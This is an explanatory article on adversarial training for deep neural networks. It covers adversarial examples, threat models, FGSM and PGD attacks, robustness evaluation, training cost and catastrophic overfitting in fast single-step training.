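# The cost and the limits of adversarial training for deep neural networks

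## How adversarial training works and what it promises

Adversarial training is a method of making neural networks harder to fool. A network that classifies images can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on one that someone has altered too slightly for a viewer to notice. Adversarial training produces such altered images while the network is learning and adjusts the network to classify them correctly. Researchers developed the method between 2013 and 2017, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes it as the dominant defence. It does make networks more robust, but it takes a great deal of computation and training data, and its protection is narrower than the name suggests.

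### Adversarial examples and threat models

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a network gets them wrong. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network answer wrongly. In one series, every altered picture was classified as "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the problem was not specific to one network.

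A claim that a network resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this specification the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Research on image classifiers usually assumes that the attacker is satisfied with any wrong answer and knows everything about the network, including its internal weights. The attacker's capabilities are then defined as a set of permitted changes to the image. The most common limit, called an ℓ∞ bound, lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can move up or down by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, or about 3%. An ℓ2 bound, also common, limits the Euclidean length of the change across the whole image, so the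 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images.

| Data set | Contents | Usual budget per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 784 grey pixels each, 10 classes | 0.3 of the brightness range |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 3,072 colour values each, 10 classes | 8/255 (about 0.03) |
| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 (about 0.016) |

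The MNIST budget is much larger because nearly every pixel in its images is black or white, and people can still read the digits after a large change. Researchers report each network's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### Why tiny changes add up

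A 3% change is harmless in any single pixel but can cause trouble across a whole image because there are so many pixels. A very simple classifier shows why. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "cat", say, and a total below zero means "dog". Take a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The image scores +3, a clear "cat".

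An attacker with a budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.003, so changing all 3,072 values reduces it by about 9.6, from +3 to −6.6. The classifier now outputs "dog", with more than twice its former margin. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by less than 0.2, because most of the changes would cancel.

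Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy put the argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the best attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. On a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

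They also thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. That part of the argument is less secure. Many deep networks behave like a patchwork of linear functions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an attack crosses more of the patches than a random change does, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. The sum over thousands of pixels explains why small changes can have such a large effect, but it probably does not fully explain how they do so in a deep network.

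### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights that keep the average loss low, the loss being a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside that average:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, δ is one such change, L is the loss, and E denotes the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible while the weights are held fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep even this worst loss small. The label y stays the same, on the premise that no permitted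 change alters what the image shows.

This formula is appealing because it does not refer to any particular attack. If the worst-case loss at an image is close to zero, no permitted change to that image will fool the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues offered this as a concrete guarantee, in contrast to earlier defences built against specific known attacks.

The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum loss, which no practical method is sure to do for a deep network. The loss an attack reaches may fall short of that maximum, so training minimizes an estimate that may be too low. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the estimate was good. They attacked individual test images from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the attacks ended at widely separated points. They conjectured that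 an attacker who relies on gradients would not find much more damaging changes, but acknowledged that isolated ones might exist where such searches do not reach.

They relied on Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, for the outer part. It implies that one can reduce the worst-case loss by finding the worst change to an image, treating that change as fixed and taking an ordinary training step on the altered image. The theorem's conditions do not hold exactly for deep networks, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds the worst change only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

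Whether adversarial training can succeed depends on the size of the network. A boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side must be more complex than one that only separates the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks this way, some of them gave the same answer to every input, although the same networks learned the task well from unaltered images.

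### FGSM, PGD and the training loop

Goodfellow and colleagues devised the simplest attack in use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It begins by running the image through the network and computing the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to compute gradients, then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would increase or decrease the loss. FGSM discards the size of each gradient, keeps its sign, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

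x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier, this is the attack in the cat-and-dog example, and no permitted change increases the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a single full-sized step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection brings it back within the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8. A pixel with a value of 100 can therefore end anywhere between 92 and 108. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 97. If all seven gradients point upwards, the value climbs by 2 at a time to 107, and the projection then holds it at 108. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the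 sign of this pixel's gradient along the way, the value moves back down, which cannot happen in FGSM's single step.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, write out the whole training procedure. For one image, a photograph of a cat, it runs as follows:

1. Draw a random change δ within the budget.
2. Add δ to the photograph, compute the loss for the label "cat", and compute its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
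3. Move δ one small step in the direction that increases the loss, and clip it back to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken all its steps.
5. Give the network the altered photograph, still with the label "cat", and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

The program then goes on to the next image. In practice it applies the same steps to batches of images. When the photograph comes up again, the weights have changed and the old δ may no longer fool the network, so the program runs the attack again from the start. Ordinary training uses only step 5, so adding a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation in total.

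### From the first experiments to PGD training

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data in 2013 to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, and a small network's error rate fell from 1.6% to below 1.2%. They found each example with a slow numerical search, whereas FGSM was fast enough to generate new examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM, giving equal weight to clean and altered images, and their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained the same kind of network with random noise of the same size instead, its error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes.

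Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet and found its main weakness. They trained with single-step attacks and a range of budgets. Against a single-step attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. Against an attack that took many small steps within the same budget, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary one. They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. This happens because a single step computed from the correct label leaves a predictable pattern in the image, and the network can learn to infer the label from that pattern. Training on multi-step attacks did not help, and they suspected that much larger networks would be needed to benefit from it.

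The following year, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on smaller images, using PGD and large enough networks. Without adversarial training, their MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. After adversarial training, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts.

CIFAR-10 proved harder. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, a level that Mądry and colleagues called "far from satisfactory". By comparison, *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.01% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 0.00%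 under twenty-step PGD.

### How researchers measure robust accuracy

The fall from 56.1% to 45.8% occurred on a single network, and only the attack changed. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing this share exactly is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change, and the image still counts as safe. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can only lower.

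Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no permitted change will make the network misclassify them. This bound is often far too low, but in favourable cases it is close to the upper bound found by attacking the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, cite an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their own attacks show that it is no more than 93.96%.

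AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The variety matters because a network can defeat one kind of attack by accident. On one CIFAR-10 network, the output scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss was rounded to zero, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's answers, made the attack work again.

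Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and their MNIST network lost about one. These small drops are good evidence for PGD training, since both networks had been public targets for years.

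Later networks are much better. The best CIFAR-10 result listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same clean images. For 41 of the robust CIFAR-10 networks, there is a published result for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower. Other differences in training may account for part of this gap, because the ordinary figures come from separate projects.

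### What the objective covers

The formula of Mądry and colleagues averages over all the images the task could supply. Only the training set is available during training, so Wong and colleagues replace the average with a sum that has one term for each training example. Each term covers all the inputs within ε of one image. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these inputs lie in a 3,072-dimensional box centred on the image and at most 16 brightness levels wide along each dimension. A network that met the objective perfectly would give the correct label to every input in every such box.

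The objective directly constrains the network only inside the boxes around the training images. A test image has its own box, and the network's accuracy there depends on how well it generalises from the training images. Inputs far from all the training data add nothing to the sum, so the objective does not prevent failures on them. The sum also leaves out other kinds of change. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its subject obvious but can change many pixel values by far more than 8 levels. Larger changes of the same kind are not covered either. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that.

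Researchers accept these limits knowingly. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues defend the narrow threat model because it is precise enough for others to refute a claim of robustness, and because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. But a network that withstands small changes may still fail against a realistic attacker. Someone who writes a malicious program, for example, can make large changes to it as long as the program still does its damage.

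## What it costs to attack every training example

The repeated attacks in PGD training take up most of its running time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, timed a CIFAR-10 run with a ten-step attack. It took 2,027 minutes, of which 1,813 went into making adversarial examples and 214 into adjusting the weights. Making the examples once and storing them would remove nearly all of the time spent on attacks. When researchers tried this, the retrained networks recognised the stored examples but still failed on new ones.

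### Why stored examples go out of date

An adversarial example is a worst case only for the weights it was computed from. The attack on the linear cat-and-dog classifier lowered a cat's score from +3 to −6.6. Suppose that training then reverses the signs of 40% of the weights, and that the unaltered photograph still scores +3. The stored changes to the pixels with reversed weights now raise the score, which cancels most of the attack. The old adversarial example scores +1.1 and is correctly classified as a cat. But a fresh attack on the new weights still lowers the score to −6.6, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before.

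Real networks do gain some protection from training on a fixed batch of adversarial examples. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used an attack on MNIST that changes a few pixels by as much as possible. It made an ordinary network give the wrong answer they had chosen 97.1% of the time, and its successful examples changed about 4% of the pixels. They then added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training set, trained a new network and ran the attack again on it. The success rate fell by 7.2%, to about 90%, and the number of pixels the attack had to change rose by 37.5%.

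Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack called DeepFool to make 50,000 adversarial examples for CIFAR-10, as many as there are training images, and retrained the network with them. The retrained network correctly classified 90.13% of a separate set of stored adversarial examples. But when they ran DeepFool again on the retrained network, it fooled the network on 99% of images, the same rate as before retraining. A second attack gave almost the same figures. Retraining did work against an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image, reducing its success rate from 82% to 13%.

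The 99% figure overstates the failure. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the network and has no fixed budget, so it would also succeed against a robust network, only with larger changes. The experiment shows that accuracy on stored examples is a poor predictor of accuracy on fresh ones, but telling whether retraining helped would require comparing the sizes of the changes, as Papernot and colleagues did.

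In the experiments in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), the retrained network also resisted about 90% of the known examples, but new ones were easy to make. The paper concludes that adversarial training is a "never-ending defense", since each round of retraining can be followed by another round of attacks. That is a fair description of retraining on stored batches. PGD training shortens each round to a single update of the weights, using examples made for the current weights. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in batches of 128, a run of 200 epochs (passes through the training set) has about 78,000 updates.

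Adversarial examples go out of date gradually, however. Zheng and colleagues took examples made for the network one, two and three epochs earlier and tested them on the current network. All three sets scored above 0.93 on a scale where 1 means the examples work equally well on both versions. An old example is also a good starting point for a new attack. On CIFAR-10, taking one attack step per epoch and carrying the result forward for ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh twelve-step attack.

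Reusing adversarial examples from earlier in training presents two problems. Early in training, the weights change so quickly that old examples are of little use. Training programs also randomly shift, crop or flip each photograph every time they use it, so a stored change no longer lines up with the picture. Both problems have workarounds, which some of the faster training methods use. The attack therefore has to account for the current weights, but it does not always have to start from scratch.

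### Counting the passes

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. A K-step attack adds K of each to every update. If a forward and a backward pass together count as one, ordinary training on 50,000 images for 200 epochs makes 10 million passes. A ten-step attack adds 100 million, raising the total to 110 million, eleven times as many. The operation counts in *SORA* (2026) give the same ratio, with 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for ten-step PGD training and one of each for ordinary training.

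Extra processors speed up the work by attacking many images at once, but the ten steps for each image have to run one after another because each step starts where the previous one ended.

Published estimates of the extra computation differ, mainly because researchers count different things. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is the count above. Wong and colleagues give N times for an N-step attack, leaving out the training pass itself. This omission matters little for ten steps but a great deal for one. FGSM uses one step, so "N times" would mean that training with it takes no more computation than ordinary training, yet Wong and colleagues themselves equate one epoch of FGSM training with two ordinary epochs.

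Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, arrive at a lower figure, 9 times for ten steps. They measure everything in forward passes. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so one update costs 3 units. An attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, which halves the work of the backward pass, so the step costs 2 units instead of 3. Their training method is a variant called TRADES, whose loss also compares the network's outputs on the clean and the altered image. One update then adds up as follows:

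| Operation | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps at 2 each | 20 |
| Clean image, as a reference for the attack | 1 |
| Clean and altered image, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The 27 units are 9 times the 3 units of an ordinary update. Plain PGD training doesn't need the clean image, so by the same accounting it would take 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as many as ordinary training. The main disagreement is over how much computation one attack step takes, which Shafahi and colleagues count as a full training step and Bartoldson and colleagues count as two-thirds of one.

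Shafahi and colleagues reported running times for CIFAR-100, a data set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, training with a two-step attack took 2,053 and training with a seven-step attack took 5,157. The time rose almost exactly linearly, by about 621 minutes for each attack step. An attack step therefore took about 77% as long as a training step, which is between the two estimates.

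### Measured times, 2019 to 2026

In the best-known comparison, on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 13 hours (780 minutes) for ordinary training and nearly four days (5,418 minutes) for training with a seven-step attack. At that rate, trying a handful of settings one after another takes weeks.

Adversarial training on ImageNet was out of reach for most researchers at the time. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects, one using 128 V100 graphics processors and the other 53 P100s, both Nvidia data-centre models. These counts don't measure the total computation, which also depends on how long the processors ran.

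Zheng and colleagues report a much larger ratio, nearly 100 to 1. Their ordinary MNIST run took 39.7 seconds and their adversarial run 3,933. The number of attack steps explains only part of this gap. They trained each network until it stopped improving, and weight updates alone took 210 seconds in the adversarial run, more than five times the length of the whole ordinary run, so it evidently needed several times as many epochs. The attack also made each of those epochs about 19 times as long as the updates alone would have taken. A comparison that fixes the number of epochs in advance leaves out the slower learning, so it may understate the time needed to train a network to its full accuracy.

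More recent timings come from much faster processors. *Ignition Phase* (2025) gives timings for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports timings for MNIST training with 1 to 40 attack steps. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a residual network smaller than ResNet-50 on three data sets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet.

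| Source | Training run | Attack steps (K) | Ordinary | Adversarial | Ratio | K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, whole run | 7 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 | 8 |
| *Ignition Phase* | ResNet-50, one epoch | 20 | 19.25 s | 123.85 s | 6.4 | 21 |
| Johnson and Rim | MNIST, one epoch | 10 | about 5.4 s | 32.3 s | 6.0 | 11 |
| Johnson and Rim | MNIST, one epoch | 40 | about 5.4 s | 110.5 s | 20.5 | 41 |
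| Asante and colleagues | CIFAR-10, whole run | 10 | 3.25 min | 18.73 min | 5.8 | 11 |
| Asante and colleagues | CIFAR-100, whole run | 10 | 8.07 min | 36.63 min | 4.5 | 11 |
| Asante and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, whole run | 10 | 64.68 min | 230.21 min | 3.6 | 11 |

The ratios are similar for speech recognition. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), adapting the speech model Whisper-Medium to about 30 hours of Polish recordings took 0.42 hours per epoch with ordinary training and 2.91 hours with adversarial training. For a second model, the times were 0.14 and 1.00 hours, so adversarial training took about seven times as long for both models. Whisper's peak memory use rose only from 17.2 to 18.9 gigabytes. The attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory, so a longer attack need not require a processor with more memory.

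All the ratios in the table are below K + 1, and the recent ones are also below what Bartoldson and colleagues' accounting would predict. This is probably partly because an epoch includes work that the attack does not repeat, such as loading the images, altering them at random and updating the weights. Johnson and Rim fitted their times with the formula 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch, where 5.4 seconds is the time for an ordinary epoch and each attack step adds about half that time. A low ratio can therefore be a sign of slow ordinary training, because time wasted on loading data increases the fixed part without making the attack any faster.

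The figures from Asante and colleagues need the same caution. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images of the same size, and the networks differed only in their number of outputs. Yet ordinary training took 3.25 minutes on one and 8.07 on the other. Something other than the data must have differed between the runs, so we can learn little about the data sets from the difference between their ratios, 5.8 and 4.5.

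The training times of 5,418 minutes and under 19 minutes come from different networks with different robustness, so they don't show an almost 300-fold speedup for the same result. Asante and colleagues used a smaller network and evidently trained it only briefly, since their ordinarily trained version reached only 83.46% clean accuracy, compared with 95.01% for Shafahi and colleagues. After full PGD training, the smaller network's robust accuracy was 36.09% under a 50-step attack, while the network that took 5,418 minutes to train reached 45.29% under a 100-step attack with the same perturbation budget.

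### How much of the cost is avoidable

Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the public code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, where seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 4,966 minutes. They then set a target of 45% robust accuracy, roughly what that code achieves, and reached it in 17.5 minutes, also with a seven-step attack. A 68.8-minute run reached 50.69% robust accuracy, above the 45.80% reported for the original, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.46% compared with 87.30%.

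This 284-fold saving came from running fewer epochs and making each one faster. The number of epochs fell from 205 to 10, mainly because the learning rate (the size of each weight update) rose steadily to a high peak and then fell. The time per epoch fell from 1,456 seconds to 105 because the network was smaller and the arithmetic used fewer digits, which newer graphics processors handle much faster. Much of the original four days was therefore due to an inefficient training recipe and a larger network than the target required.

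The faster recipe hardly changed the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training time. Wong and colleagues also timed a method that makes only one pass per image, as ordinary training does, and it took 13.08 seconds per epoch. Seven-step PGD took 104.94 seconds, or 8.0 times as long, matching the expected ratio of K + 1. The improvements to the recipe came from a competition to speed up ordinary training, and they benefit both kinds of training about equally. Better engineering can cut an adversarial run from days to minutes, but the run still takes several times as long as an ordinary one with the same improvements. This matters most for large networks and data sets, where ordinary training already takes a lot of computation. For language models, searching for a damaging text can take far more computation than a few gradient steps.

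A poor implementation can also cancel a theoretical saving. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked only selected images in each batch, which cut their CIFAR-10 run from 255.62 minutes to 198.53. This is a saving of 22%, though they call it "nearly" a twofold reduction. Asante and colleagues tested one of the same selection rules, which picks images by how narrowly the network classifies them correctly, and attacked only a fifth of the images. Judging by the number of passes through the network, this should have taken about a third as long as attacking all of them. It took 99.94 minutes, more than five times as long as the 18.73 minutes for full PGD training. The selection rule needs only one additional forward pass per image, so nearly all of the extra time must have come from the implementation.

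Some of the extra computation is inherent to the method. It requires finding the worst change to each image under the current weights, and even an approximate search needs information about how those weights respond to the image. Ordinary training does not collect that information. Once trained, though, the network classifies an image as quickly as an ordinary network of the same design.

How thorough the search has to be is a separate matter, because the objective does not prescribe a number of steps. Zheng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with attacks of different lengths and tested them all with twenty-step PGD:

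| Attack steps in training | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 min | 93.18% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 785 min | 89.95% | 41.38% |
| 5 | 1,140 min | 85.24% | 43.55% |
| 10 | 2,027 min | 87.49% | 47.07% |

Going from one attack step to three added 19 points of robust accuracy and 350 minutes of training. Going from five steps to ten added 3.5 points and another 887 minutes.

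## Experiments with cheaper attacks during training

When Zheng and colleagues cut the attack from ten steps to one, their network lost more than half of its robust accuracy. Other researchers have come much closer to the ten-step result with a similar amount of computation, either by carrying each attack over from one weight update to the next or by changing where the single step starts. However, single-step training can fail abruptly, with no sign of the failure in the training loss.

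### Free training

The backward pass that updates the weights can also supply the gradient for the pixel values at almost no extra cost. PGD training computes the two gradients in separate passes. Shafahi and colleagues take both from the same pass, in a method they call "free" adversarial training. For one batch of images, it works as follows:

1. Add the current change δ to the images and compute the loss.
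2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the pixel values.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Move δ by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss, and clip it back to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch until it has had m updates.
5. Go on to the next batch, with the last δ as its starting point.

This resembles a multi-step attack on each batch, except that the weights change between steps. To keep computation the same, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, a 200-epoch run becomes 25 epochs with eight updates per batch, which takes as many passes as ordinary training.

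On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 33.92% with m = 2, 41.15% with m = 4 and 46.82% with m = 8. The m = 8 run took 785 minutes, about as long as ordinary training and a seventh as long as seven-step PGD training, which reached 45.84%. Repeating each batch did little damage by itself. With m = 16 and no attack, clean accuracy still exceeded the PGD-trained network's 87.25%. On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four P100 processors and reached 40% robust accuracy.

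Free training loses its speed advantage over PGD training when both use a better training recipe. With the faster recipe from Wong and colleagues, each method needed about 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD training made eight passes per image in each of 10 epochs, while free training made one pass per image in each of 80 epochs, so the total number of passes was the same.

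### Fast training

Wong and colleagues used FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, but changed its starting point. Their method first moves every pixel value by a random amount within the budget of 8 brightness levels. It then computes the gradient at that point, takes one step of 10 levels and clips the total change to 8. A pixel with a value of 100 might start at 95 and move to 105. If it started at 103, the step would take it to 113, and clipping would reduce it to 108.

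Their CIFAR-10 results make it possible to separate the effect of the cheaper attack from that of the faster recipe:

| Training attack | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | Fast | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | Fast | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | Fast | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
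| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | Fast | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | Fast | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | Fast | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | Original | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | Original | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

The faster recipe and smaller network together cut PGD training time by a factor of 72. Replacing PGD with FGSM cut it by a further factor of 5.7, but robust accuracy fell by 4.6 points. Part of this second reduction came from running fewer epochs. Judging by the time per epoch, the PGD run had about 39 epochs and the FGSM run about 29. To reach 45% robust accuracy, FGSM took 6.3 minutes and PGD took 17.5, so FGSM was 2.8 times as fast.

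Wong and colleagues concluded that robust training is no harder than ordinary training, although their method takes two passes per image instead of one. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, it reached 43.43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.28% in 52 hours. With the usual limit of 4/255, free training was slightly more robust (31.08% against 30.18%) and its clean accuracy was 5 points higher.

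### Catastrophic overfitting

The two networks with 0.00% robust accuracy suffered what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains some robustness early in training and then suddenly loses it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an example on CIFAR-10 in which, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

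Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the network every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In measurements 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well.

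A network can resist FGSM and still fail against PGD because FGSM tries only one point. Suppose the loss rises over the first 2 brightness levels in the FGSM direction, then falls, and is low at 8. FGSM jumps to 8 and produces a harmless image. PGD moves in smaller steps and stays near the peak, because the gradient reverses beyond it. *SORA* reports a similar pattern in a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was high under FGSM steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply under steps of 2/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, likewise found that a new decision boundary forms along the FGSM direction, so small steps fool the network more easily than large ones.

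After the collapse, the images that the training attack produces no longer fool the network. Training on them has much the same effect as training on clean images, so the network rarely recovers by itself.

### What causes the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM examples are too uniform because they contain only full-sized changes, whereas a random start also produces smaller ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training a network on ten-step PGD examples, with every value of the final change pushed to the full budget. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. Full-sized changes are therefore harmless if the attack takes several steps to choose their directions.

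Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 10, the 37.5% of values that start between −8 and −2 end between 2 and 8, and the rest are clipped to 8. The root-mean-square change is therefore about 7.1 levels instead of 8. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 and no random start gave them 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with a random start. Their explanation also fits the failure at a step of 16 levels (16/255), which takes every starting value to the full budget.

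The size of the change matters because the gradient that FGSM follows tends to become less reliable with distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well the gradient at an image lined up with the gradient at a random point nearby, and found that this alignment dropped sharply during the collapse. They then added a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss, a method they call GradAlign. With a random start, FGSM training had worked at budgets up to 9/255, compared with 6/255 without one, but robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at larger budgets, which is good evidence that the loss of alignment helps cause it.

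However, the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stopped clipping the result of the random start and the step, which makes the changes larger. Yet robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked at budgets of up to 11/255. The explanation in *SORA* fits this result better. If the attack always moves by the same amount, the network can lower the loss at that distance and leave it high elsewhere. Without clipping, the size of the change varies more from pixel to pixel, so this shortcut is harder to learn.

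Random starts may also help networks recover from a collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy every 10 batches and found that even a successful run of fast training had collapsed and then recovered within a few batches. Measurements taken once per epoch had missed this. Recovery became less reliable in longer runs. None of their 25 runs planned for 100 epochs got past epoch 70 without a lasting collapse. Their remedy is to check robust accuracy every 20 batches and switch briefly to ten-step PGD whenever it drops by more than 10 points.

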